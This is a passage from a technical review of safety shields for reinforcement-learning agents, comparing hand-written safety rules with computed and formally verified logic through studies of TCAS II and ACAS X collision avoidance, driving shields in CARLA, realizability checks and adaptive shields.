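Two related methods make risk part of the agent's state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for finite environments where the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. It claims strict safety guarantees throughout training without losing the optimal policy. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds a risk budget to the state and adjusts the agent's action probabilities to keep the expected cost within that budget. The paper shows that this preserves the optimal policy in deterministic environments. Because ProSh has no model of the environment, its safety during training depends on the accuracy of a learned cost estimate.

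A risk budget could in principle avoid the coin-flip problem. If the agent has to divide its budget between left and right before the flip, the shield can check how much risk the agent has reserved for the other side.

### How much each shield allowed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in the slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, where a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. They tested a greedy, a timid and a random agent in each task, as in the drone example earlier. The table shows results for a limit of 20%.

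| Task | Agent | Failure, no shield | Allowed, zero-risk shield | Allowed, additive delta-shield | Failure, additive delta-shield | Allowed, online shield | Failure, online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger drone task | Greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 13.9% | 73.3% | 19.7% |
| Larger drone task | Timid | 1.6% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Larger drone task | Random | About 100% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 10.1% | 76.3% | 4.4% |
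| Smaller drone task | Greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | About 100% | 24.0% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Smaller drone task | Timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | About 100% | 1.4% | 81.0% | 0.9% |
| Power management | Greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | About 100% | 47.9% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

The benefit of letting a shield tolerate some risk depends heavily on the agent. In the larger drone task, replacing the zero-risk shield with the online one raised the share of allowed actions by 57 percentage points for the greedy agent, but by less than one point for the other two. The timid agent gained little because the zero-risk shield already allowed nearly all its actions.

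The random agent had more to gain, and its failure rate of 4.4% was far below the limit. This is probably because the online shield permits a risky choice only after a history it has already recorded, and a random agent keeps producing new histories. A *memoryless* version, which permits a choice in a given state whatever came before, allowed nearly all of the random agent's actions in the power-management task, compared with 83.1% for the online shield. But for the greedy agent in the larger drone task, the memoryless version allowed no more actions than the zero-risk shield.

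The online shield can also interfere with an agent that needs no shield. In the smaller drone task, the timid agent failed in 1.4% of runs without a shield, below the 20% limit, but the online shield still blocked about a fifth of its actions.

The additive delta-shield exceeded the limit for the greedy agent in the smaller drone task and in power management, where it blocked almost nothing. In the larger drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the online shield did. A delta-shield may be the better choice for a particular agent, but only if someone checks the resulting failure rate, because the shield's design does not guarantee that the rate will stay within the limit.

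Heck and colleagues did not report the agents' rewards, so these figures measure permissiveness, not how much reward the agents lose. The guarantees also assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

### Choosing the limit

Raising the limit can have almost no effect at first and then a large one. For the greedy agent in the larger drone task, the online shield allowed 16.0% of actions at a limit of 1%, the same as the zero-risk shield, but 24.7% at 5% and 73.3% at 20%. In the corridor, the shield allowed 2% of the greedy agent's actions. A limit of 5% didn't change that share, while a limit of 20% raised it to 93.6%. The agent's own risk of failure there was 12.5%, already below the 20% limit, so it hardly needed a shield at that setting.

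*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested cut-offs of 1% and 0.1% for the risk of a single action in MiniGridSafe, its collection of grid worlds for safety research. In the lava-crossing task, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilted. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava.

The cut-off determines how far the agent has to stay from the lava. In a simplified version of the task, where the agent reaches the lava only by slipping several times in a row, the risk is 10% right beside the lava, 1% with one cell in between and 0.1% with two. Making the cut-off ten times stricter therefore keeps the agent one cell farther away. The extra distance hardly matters on a wide grid, but it could close the only route through a narrow passage.

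Shielded agents did well in this task with both cut-offs, and the paper doesn't report that the stricter one reduced reward. In a second task, where the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent, the paper used a cut-off of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned little reward. Tolerating no risk evidently didn't stop the shielded agent from succeeding there, because the grid left a safe way to the goal whatever the opponent did.

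A limit is harder to apply when the designer has to estimate the probabilities from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, with a limit of 20%. A *robust* shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. Heck and colleagues use "optimistic" in a different sense. The robust shield protects against errors in the estimate, but it can prevent the agent from ever trying the action. The agent then collects no data to narrow the range, so the shield may keep blocking the action even if its true risk is only 12%.

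## Hand-built rules compared with computed safety logic

Engineers can write a safety rule by hand even when they have too little data to estimate how an environment behaves. The rule needs only a sign of danger that a sensor can measure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a response, such as braking. The engineer makes the rule more or less cautious by choosing a safety margin, usually without calculating how much safe behaviour that margin will block.

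Suppose a warehouse truck brakes whenever anything comes within 2 metres. After a near miss with a worker, the engineer raises the distance to 3 metres and checks that the truck now stops in time. The engineer has more reason to widen the margin than to narrow it, because people report near misses but not unnecessary stops, such as braking for a shelf the truck would have passed safely. A small loss from the wider margin, such as one delivery in twenty, could go unnoticed for years.

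A hand-built rule is easy to read and change, and it can require less knowledge than a computed shield. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that a model that proposes one safe action in every state may be easier to build than one that judges the safety of every action.

These advantages shrink as people add exceptions and special cases. The collision-avoidance system on airliners is an extreme example. It also allows an unusually direct comparison, because engineers later computed a replacement and tested both systems in the same simulated encounters.

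### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

Large airliners worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. It is a backup for occasions when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. When a collision looks possible, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots such as "climb", but it does not fly the aircraft itself. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, describe its logic, which in simplified form works as follows:

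1. **Range.** TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots will meet in 22.5 seconds. If this time is below a threshold, which is typically longer at high altitude, TCAS goes on to the next test.
2. **Altitude.** TCAS extends both flight paths in a straight line and checks whether the aircraft will be too close in height when they pass.
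3. **Direction.** It projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilots react after five seconds and then reach 1,500 feet per minute. It prefers the direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, provided that this gives enough separation.
4. **Strength.** It selects the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. "Do not climb" may be sufficient.
5. **Review.** It keeps repeating the projection, and can strengthen the advisory or reverse its direction.

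TCAS adds many other rules to these steps. For example, two aircraft that approach each other very slowly can get dangerously near while the time in step 1 is still long. TCAS therefore also uses a shorter time, which allows for the other aircraft accelerating towards it. Other rules suppress alerts when the aircraft will pass far apart horizontally.

A straight-line projection doesn't account for the possibility that an aircraft will turn or change its rate of climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that such systems compensate by enlarging the zone they treat as a conflict. In studies of TCAS, a *near mid-air collision* means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The vertical threshold in step 2 is at least 600 feet, six times the vertical distance in that definition.

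### What the 600-foot threshold costs

In the United States, an aircraft flying under instrument rules may legally pass 500 feet above or below one flying under visual rules. That distance is less than the threshold, so two such aircraft can set off an advisory even though both are flying level at their proper heights.

*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 advisories recorded around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and Southern California in 2008 and 2009. About 66% came from encounters with the standard 500-foot separation, and another 7% came from aircraft that levelled off 1,000 feet apart. TCAS has no data on where pilots intend to level off, so it projects the climb or descent in a straight line past that height.

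A count of these alerts overstates how much they disrupt flights. The designers set the thresholds so that level aircraft 500 feet apart would receive the advisory "monitor vertical speed", an instruction to stay level. In at least 80% of the encounters with standard separation, the advisory was either this one or one that required only a slower climb or descent. Counting alerts gives these the same weight as an order to climb, just as counting overrides gives a tiny steering correction the same weight as an emergency stop.

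Olszta and Olson also started from recorded alerts, so their figures show what share of alerts was probably unnecessary, not the false-positive rate.

Lowering a threshold in TCAS II is difficult because the thresholds and rules depend on one another. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a correction to one part of the logic that had unexpected effects elsewhere, and mention rules "whose justification has been lost". An engineer can read each line, but only a small group of people really understand the logic, according to Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted in *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014).

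### Computing the advisories instead

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its engineers do not write rules for when to alert. They build a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assign a cost to each unwelcome event. A computer then finds the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every situation. An early version by Kochenderfer and colleagues used a very simple cost for each encounter:

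cost = C + λA

Here C is 1 if a near mid-air collision occurs and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system issues an alert and 0 otherwise. The number λ is the penalty for an alert relative to the penalty for a near mid-air collision. With λ = 0.01, a hundred alerts carry the same total penalty as one near mid-air collision.

The state in this version has five variables: the difference in altitude, the time until the aircraft pass, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and any advisory already in force. The computer divides these into a grid and applies *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass. The penalty at that moment is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. For each state one step earlier, the computer adds the penalty for each possible advisory to the probability-weighted average penalty of the states that could follow.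 It keeps the advisory with the lowest total and moves back another step.

This calculation includes the value of waiting. Suppose λ is 0.01, and an alert now would leave a 0.1% chance of collision. Its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. If the system waits instead, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will drift clear and need no alert. In the remaining 10% of cases, the system alerts late, with a 1% chance of collision. The chance of collision is again 0.1%, but the system alerts in only one case out of ten, so the expected cost falls to 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.002 and the computed logic waits.

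In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs in a stored table once a second. In an example from Castle, the table gives a cost of 0.8 for no alert and 0.1 for levelling off, so ACAS X advises the pilots to level off. Because the sensors are imperfect, it works with a set of possible states weighted by likelihood. Unlike a verified shield for an absolute requirement, it can accept a small risk in an unlikely state if avoiding that risk would require too many alerts.

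Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that an optimal logic of this kind is efficient, meaning that no other logic has the same alert rate and a lower collision rate, or the same collision rate and a lower alert rate. The proof applies within the model, and the computed logic matches the optimal one only if the grid is fine enough. In their simulations, simpler methods sometimes did better than the computed logic, mainly because of the grid's approximations. The proof also gives no upper limit on the collision rate, which depends on λ. ACAS X is *optimised*, but that does not make it *verified*, because a logic can make the best possible trade between alerts and collisions and still allow collisions.

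### Alert rates and collision risk

The standard measure of safety in these studies is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 5% means the system removes 95% of the risk.

| Study | Year | Encounters | Collision risk | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 2010 | 500,000 simulated encounters with an aircraft that had no avoidance system | Risk ratio 5.5% with TCAS II, 13.6% with the computed logic | In 51.1% of encounters with TCAS II, 13.1% with the computed logic |
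| Holland and colleagues | 2013 | Millions of simulated encounters for risk, over 100,000 recorded ones for alerts | Risk ratio 3.60% with TCAS II, 1.48% with ACAS X | 59% fewer with ACAS X |
| Rosenkrans | 2014 | Simulated encounters, with ACAS X combining several sources of position data | With ACAS X, 40% to 60% of the risk with TCAS II | 30% to 40% fewer with ACAS X |

The 2010 prototype alerted about a quarter as often as TCAS II, but its risk ratio was more than twice as high. It could only order a climb or a descent and could not change that order afterward, while TCAS II could strengthen or reverse its advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues also set a high penalty for alerts in this preliminary test (λ = 0.1), so ten alerts counted as much as one near mid-air collision.

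In their detailed results, which leave out altimeter bias, the prototype would issue about 380,000 fewer alerts than TCAS II per million encounters and allow about 96 more near mid-air collisions. With λ = 0.1, each alert counts as a tenth of a near mid-air collision, so the reduction in alerts is worth 38,000 near mid-air collisions and the prototype scores far better. TCAS II scores better only if one near mid-air collision counts for more than about 4,000 alerts. The designer has to choose the weighting because the computation can't determine which one is right, and a bad choice leads it to optimize for the wrong objective.

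By 2013, ACAS X had both fewer alerts and a lower collision risk than TCAS II in identical simulated encounters, with the same models of sensor noise and pilot response. ACAS X also halved the risk from collisions that the avoidance system itself causes, from 1.62% to 0.81% of the risk without any system. Since ACAS X was safer with far fewer alerts, some of the caution in TCAS II's hand-built logic was evidently unnecessary.

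Alerts fell most where the 600-foot threshold had caused the most unnecessary ones. ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts than TCAS II in encounters with 500-foot separation. When two level aircraft approached head-on 500 feet apart in height, TCAS II always alerted and ACAS X did not. However, ACAS X issued only 28% fewer advisories ordering a climb or descent, which are the most disruptive, so pilots' workload probably fell by less than the total number of alerts.

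The 59% figure, which one passage in the paper gives as 50%, may also overstate the gain. The recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably leave out cases where ACAS X would have alerted but TCAS II did not. Holland and colleagues also used these records to tune ACAS X, which may have made its results look better than they would on new ones. The smaller reduction in 2014 came from a later version with different position data, so it does not show how much the earlier figure overstated the gain.

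### People still tune the computed logic

ACAS X reached these results only after nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS II, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Holland and colleagues raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The final version reversed its advice about two thirds less often than TCAS II.

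The engineers therefore still examined bad cases and made corrections by hand, as the designers of TCAS had done. But they made each correction by changing a cost or adding a new one, and the computer then recalculated the best advisory for every state, so they didn't have to trace the effects of each change through a large collection of rules.

The resulting table is harder to read than a rule. Holland and colleagues charted the advisory at each altitude and time to see how the logic behaved. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected that certification would have to depend partly on confidence in the method that generates the table, because engineers might not be able to understand the table directly.

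A later evaluation suggests that some of TCAS II's margin may have been useful. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) compared TCAS II with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X intended to replace it. In each simulated encounter, both aircraft carried the same system. Van Beek varied the geometry of the encounters and ran each one 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. ACAS Xa generally had a lower probability of a near mid-air collision.

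However, ACAS Xa was generally more sensitive to pilots who responded late or not at all, and to errors in measured altitude. Making one of these conditions twice as bad roughly doubled ACAS Xa's collision probability. This may be because its later alerts leave less time to make up for a slow response. ACAS Xa usually started from a lower risk than TCAS II, so its greater sensitivity didn't necessarily make it more dangerous. Still, a margin that looks wasteful in standard tests can protect against conditions those tests leave out.

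In 2014 the FAA expected the ACAS X standard to receive final approval in 2018. At the end of 2021, van Beek still described TCAS II as the only system of its kind in use. All the comparisons above come from simulation, so they do not show how ACAS X performs in airline service.

These studies also don't measure reward cost. Alerts are only a stand-in for delay, fuel and workload, and none of the studies converts them into a single return. Both systems advise pilots, who can ignore the advice, whereas a learned policy can't ignore its shield and can learn to propose different actions in response to it.

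### Two driving shields in CARLA

Zoon tested shields around a learned policy in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the harder of two tasks, a car had to follow traffic along a single lane, choosing one of eleven throttle and brake settings every 1.5 seconds. Its reward at each step was its speed as a fraction of the maximum speed, or −1 for a collision. It learned with a double deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action.

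Zoon built two post-shields, the Safety Checking Shield and the Safe Initial Policy Shield. Both test the agent's actions in order of preference and carry out the first that passes.

The *checking shield* predicts the car's speed and position after the action, and assumes that the vehicle in front stops at once. It allows the action if the predicted gap is greater than

v² / (2b) + 10 metres

where v is the car's predicted speed and b is its maximum braking rate. At 12 metres per second, with a braking rate of 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 9 metres to stop and the shield requires 19. If the car holds its speed, it travels 18 metres before the next decision, so it needs a gap of more than 37 metres now.

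The *policy shield* starts from a hand-tuned rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates how hard a car should accelerate or brake when following another. Zoon made the rule very cautious by setting the target gap to 30 metres plus the distance the car travels in four seconds. At 12 metres per second, behind a vehicle moving at the same speed, the target is 78 metres.

The shield strictly enforces this rule only when the gap is no more than the braking distance plus a buffer, which is 19 metres in the same example if the buffer is again 10 metres. It allows any action once the gap is large enough for the car to accelerate fully for one step and still stop, about 48 metres in this example. Between those distances, the agent may depart further from the rule as the gap grows. At 60 metres, the rule alone would make the car brake, but the shield lets the agent choose any action.

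Zoon trained five agents with each method for 1,000 episodes, then tested each final policy for 100 episodes *without* its shield. The table shows the averages and standard deviations.

| Driver | Collisions per kilometre | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without a shield | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.5 |
| Agent trained with the checking shield | 0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| Agent trained with the policy shield | 0 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |
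| Hand-tuned rule alone | 0 | 5.2 ± 0.1 |

During training, neither shielded agent had any collisions, and all three methods produced similar returns. The unshielded agents drove somewhat faster during training, but they crashed. The shields therefore did not clearly reduce reward on this task. Zoon acknowledges that the trained agents' final speeds differ too little to show that shielding made the cars faster.

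Agents using the policy shield drove about 15% faster than the rule the shield was built on, also without collisions. An overcautious rule that results in slow driving can evidently still be a useful reference for a shield, if the shield relaxes the rule when there is room.

The way agents learned from overrides affected their speed more than the choice of shield did. For the results in the table, Zoon added an artificial record after each override that gave the blocked action a reward of −1. In another test with the checking shield, Zoon instead changed the learning algorithm to penalise high estimates for blocked actions. These agents reached 7.0 metres per second without collisions, although one training run failed and Zoon replaced it.

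Agents that received neither kind of signal never learned to avoid unsafe actions. By the end of training, the checking shield was overriding about a third of their actions. They averaged 6.5 metres per second and had no collisions with the shield on, but had 1.1 collisions per kilometre without it. In this case, frequent overrides made the car dependent on the shield but didn't make it slow.

Zoon supports both shields with reasoned arguments, not formal proofs. The arguments assume perfect information about positions and speeds, known acceleration for every pedal setting, and no surprises such as a child running into the road. The policy shield also increases the agent's freedom in proportion to the gap, although braking distance grows with the square of speed. The checking shield tests for the worst case, as a verified shield would, but both shields are hand-written.

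### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests both a hand-built rule and a verified shield on the same learned policy. ACAS X is computed but not verified, and it advises pilots rather than a learned policy. Zoon's agents are learned policies, but neither of their shields is verified.

The study by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to testing hand-built rules against computed safety logic, because it compared shields that use tuned switching thresholds with fully proven ones. But an optimiser, not a person, chose the thresholds, and the study did not measure reward.

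A direct test in driving could train two copies of the same untrained agent, one with a hand-set following distance and the other with a shield computed for the same car and safety requirement. Comparing their returns and collision rates would show which method reduced reward more and whether the agent with the lower return also had fewer collisions. Repeating the test with slower brakes or a wet road would show how much each result depended on the conditions the designer had expected.

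## Edge cases that rules and proofs miss

Hand-built rules and verified shields can both fail in conditions their designers did not expect, but usually for different reasons. A rule fails when its author overlooked a situation. A verified shield's proof covers every situation in its model, so the shield fails when the real world differs from that model or when no action can meet the safety requirement.

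### Gaps, conflicts and flickering thresholds

Suppose a warehouse truck brakes whenever a sensor detects something within 2 metres ahead. At the edge of a loading dock the sensor detects nothing, so the truck doesn't brake and drives off. Gaps like this are dangerous because a set of rules normally allows any action that no rule forbids.

The engineer then adds a second rule, "never stop in the fire lane". When a worker steps in front of the truck in the fire lane, one rule requires it to brake and the other forbids it to stop. The truck follows whichever rule the programmer happened to put first.

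A single threshold can also make the truck jerk. If it follows a slow cart at about 2 metres, it repeatedly brakes at 1.98 metres and drives on at 2.02. Engineers often use two thresholds instead, such as braking at 2 metres and driving on only at 2.5, which loses a little time. Computed logic can also switch back and forth, as the first version of ACAS X did with its repeated reversals.

### The late reversals of TCAS II

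The hand-built logic of TCAS II contained a more serious fault, which engineers labelled SA01. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, locate it in the rules for reversing an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend". In version 7.0 these rules rested on "certain assumptions and engineering judgement". The fault appears in encounters like this one:

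1. Two aircraft approach each other at similar heights. Their TCAS units coordinate, and advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.
2. The plan assumes that both crews comply. If the first crew descends instead, both aircraft go down together and may stay close in height.
3. TCAS can still resolve the conflict by reversing the advisories, so that the crew that has been complying now climbs.
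4. Version 7.0 sometimes reversed too late or not at all.

European modelling studies found the problem in early 2000. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided over Japan, and people were injured. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) attributes the collision to this conflict between TCAS and air traffic control. Espindle and colleagues add that TCAS did not reverse its first advisory in either case, although a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the other aircraft.

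Version 7.1 combined two change proposals. CP-112E revised the reversal rules, and CP-115 replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old advisory was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but monitoring showed that an unexpectedly high number of them did the opposite.

Espindle and colleagues tested both changes together in 500,000 simulated encounters based on US radar data. The table shows the risk ratios.

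| Situation | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| One crew does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% |

When the new version changed the vertical distance between the aircraft as they passed, it increased that distance 91% of the time and reduced it the rest of the time, so even a good correction made some encounters worse.

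The average gains are tiny. Without TCAS, about 3,000 of every million simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision, and the upgrade prevents about seven of these if one crew never responds. A fault can contribute to a fatal accident and still hardly affect an average risk ratio. The average also depends on the mix of encounters, because climbing or descending aircraft are harder for TCAS to handle. Between 60% and 75% of the aircraft in the US model were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe.

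### Where a proof stops applying

A verified shield has no gaps of this kind inside its model, but it can still fail in four ways. The trolley on the slippery floor can illustrate all four. Its model allows speeds up to 3 and a slide of one extra cell.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A state outside the model | Someone pushes the trolley to speed 4, for which the shield has no entry. |
| A requirement no action can meet | The trolley must keep moving and must also stay clear of the wall. |
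| A changed environment | Oil on the floor makes the trolley slide two cells instead of one. |
| A sensor error | The sensor reports two free cells when only one is left. The shield lets the trolley start moving, and a slide takes it into the wall. |

An algorithm can detect an impossible requirement before anyone uses the shield, but the other three problems lie outside its model.

### What formal analysis found in ACAS X

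*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) warns that the new approach of ACAS X, which is optimised but not verified, is a significant challenge for verification and certification. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, took on part of that challenge, working with the ACAS X developers on a version called run 13. The table was too large to verify directly, so they worked in three stages:

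1. For each advisory, they derived a formula for its *safe region*, the positions and speeds from which following the advisory keeps the aircraft apart.
2. They used proof software to show that no near mid-air collision can happen if every advisory respects its safe region.
3. They compared the table with these formulas at each of its 648.6 billion stored points.

With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table either chose a provably safe advisory or had no safe alternative at 97.7% of the points. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were *counterexamples*, where the table chose an advisory outside its safe region although a provably safe one was available.

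In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass in about 22 seconds. If both continue, they cross in height well before then and pass more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X advises the first aircraft "do not climb". It levels off after climbing another 155 feet, the other descends by about 1,110 feet, and they pass only 67 feet apart vertically, so the advisory creates a near mid-air collision. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve.

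In another counterexample, ACAS X gives no advisory even though an aircraft 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally is descending quickly.

The figure of 15.2 billion overstates the danger. The 2015 analysis counted an advisory as safe only if the pilot could follow it for ever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a later correction in 2016, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed pilot behaviour, which is at most 0.14% of the points. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because an advisory outside the formulas isn't necessarily unsafe.

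Other simplifications could hide dangers. Both analyses assume that each aircraft's position and speed are known perfectly and that the intruder never turns or changes its vertical speed. They also check only the stored points, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses one of these proofs to test a method for revising verified models, notes that their safety results depend on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

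Still, the comparison revealed specific faults in ACAS X before airlines depended on it. Modellers had also found SA01 before either of the two events, but Espindle and colleagues were still evaluating the correction in 2009. Finding a fault early helps only if engineers can correct it quickly. Jeannin and colleagues suggest three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. One is to check each final advisory and replace it if it falls outside its safe region, which would in effect put a verified shield around the optimised table.

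### Proving that a safe action always exists

Several sensible requirements can be impossible to meet together. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for this before deployment. They distinguish two properties of a requirement φ:

- φ is *satisfiable* if some combination of events and actions meets it.
- φ is *realizable* if, for every observation o and every history h that the shield may have stored, there is an action a for which φ(a, o, h) holds.

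Their main example is a wheeled robot that navigates an unknown area with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Collision rules forbid turning or driving into a nearby obstacle. A loop rule forbids repeating a recent action in the same place, so that the robot doesn't get stuck. In a tight corner, the collision rules might allow only three kinds of move. Once the robot has tried all three, the loop rule forbids them too, and the shield leaves no permitted action.

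The realizability check treats the observation and the history as an opponent's choices, and tests whether any combination of the two leaves the robot with no allowed action. If one does, the engineers have to change the requirement, for example by shortening the robot's memory of past actions.

Such a check may never finish if it involves continuous positions and a memory of the past. Kim and colleagues prove that it always finishes for a restricted class of requirements, in which the current state and action fully determine the next values of the variables that matter for safety. The loop rule qualifies because it covers a fixed number of steps and divides positions and actions into a finite number of cells.

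Testing is a poor substitute for the realizability check. Kim and colleagues ran several versions of the loop rule for 500 episodes each. One version left the robot without an allowed action in 336 episodes. Another, with a memory of 100 steps and 30 cells for actions, never did, but the check showed that it could.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines realizability for environments with uncertain transition probabilities. Realizability requires that an agent that has complied with the shield can continue complying, whatever an adversary has done so far.

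A realizable shield ensures that the robot always has an allowed action, but not that it makes progress. The table shows results for a fully trained robot and for the same robot without access to its lidar readings, which the shield could still use.

| Shield | Trained robot: success | Trained robot: collisions | Blind robot: success | Blind robot: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
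| Collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| Both, choosing the closest safe action | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

With only the collision rules, the blind robot often moved back and forth until its time ran out. The loop rule helped it escape, and choosing a safe turn close to the one the robot had proposed helped even more. For the trained robot, the differences were small, but the shield clearly did not reduce its success rate.

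The 1% of collisions came from limited sensing, not from a failure of the realizability check. The check covers every possible set of lidar readings, but an obstacle between two beams doesn't appear in the readings. Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

Checking every action takes time, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested a shield that made a simulated navigation task, Particle World, run 31 to 40 times slower. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions.

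Removing the shield would have been risky. In 100 random trials, none of the five best agents had a collision. Yet for each of them, a verification program found at least one input that would lead to unsafe behaviour. Corsi and colleagues therefore kept the shield but limited where it runs:

1. A sampling algorithm divides the policy's possible inputs into regions and estimates in which ones the policy always acts safely.
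2. A verifier tries to prove this for each apparently safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield may run more often than necessary.
4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

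The table gives the range across five agents for each task. In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot has to reach a target using only its own sensors.

| Task | Share of steps with shield active | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 28.6% to 44.5% | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 40.7% to 64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1.3% to 61.7% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 20.5% to 71.1% |

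The method saves computing time but should not change the reward per episode, because the shield has nothing to correct in a region where the policy is provably safe. In Particle World it also keeps the safety guarantee. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof to save time, so a region without the shield could still contain a dangerous input that the sampling missed.

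The proofs apply to one trained network, so designers have to repeat them after retraining. In Particle World this step took about 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent.

### Shields that adapt to changed conditions

Engineers can compute a new shield when conditions change, but the agent needs protection in the meantime. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) proposes widening the safety margin whenever the shield's predictions are wrong.

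A test of Fear Field used a grid of 100 cells with 16 holes. At first the robot moved one cell per action. After 350 episodes the floor became slippery and each action moved it an extra cell. The shield, still predicting a move of one cell, could let the robot fall into a hole. With Fear Field, the first wrong prediction widens the safety margin by the size of the error, here one cell. The shield then also blocks moves that it predicts will end beside a hole. Meanwhile the system collects data and retrains its model, and the margin returns to zero once the predictions have been correct for long enough.

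Over 50 trials, the agent reached an unsafe state 0.77% of the time without a shield, 0.0156% with the ordinary shield and 0.0018% with Fear Field. Fear Field prevented all unsafe states in 60% of the trials. It can't reliably prevent the first accident after a change, because it reacts only after a wrong prediction.

The extra caution also reduced the robot's reward for a time. The wider margin blocked the route the robot had learned, so it needed longer to find a new one and return to high rewards. In two of the 50 trials, it never settled on a good policy after the floor stopped being slippery. It kept entering an unsafe state and never collected the data needed to correct its model.

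*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts the shield to properties that the agent can't observe directly, such as friction and mass. A neural network learns a set of basic patterns of motion from earlier data. During operation, the system finds the combination of these patterns that best fits the latest movements and uses it to predict the next state, without retraining the policy.

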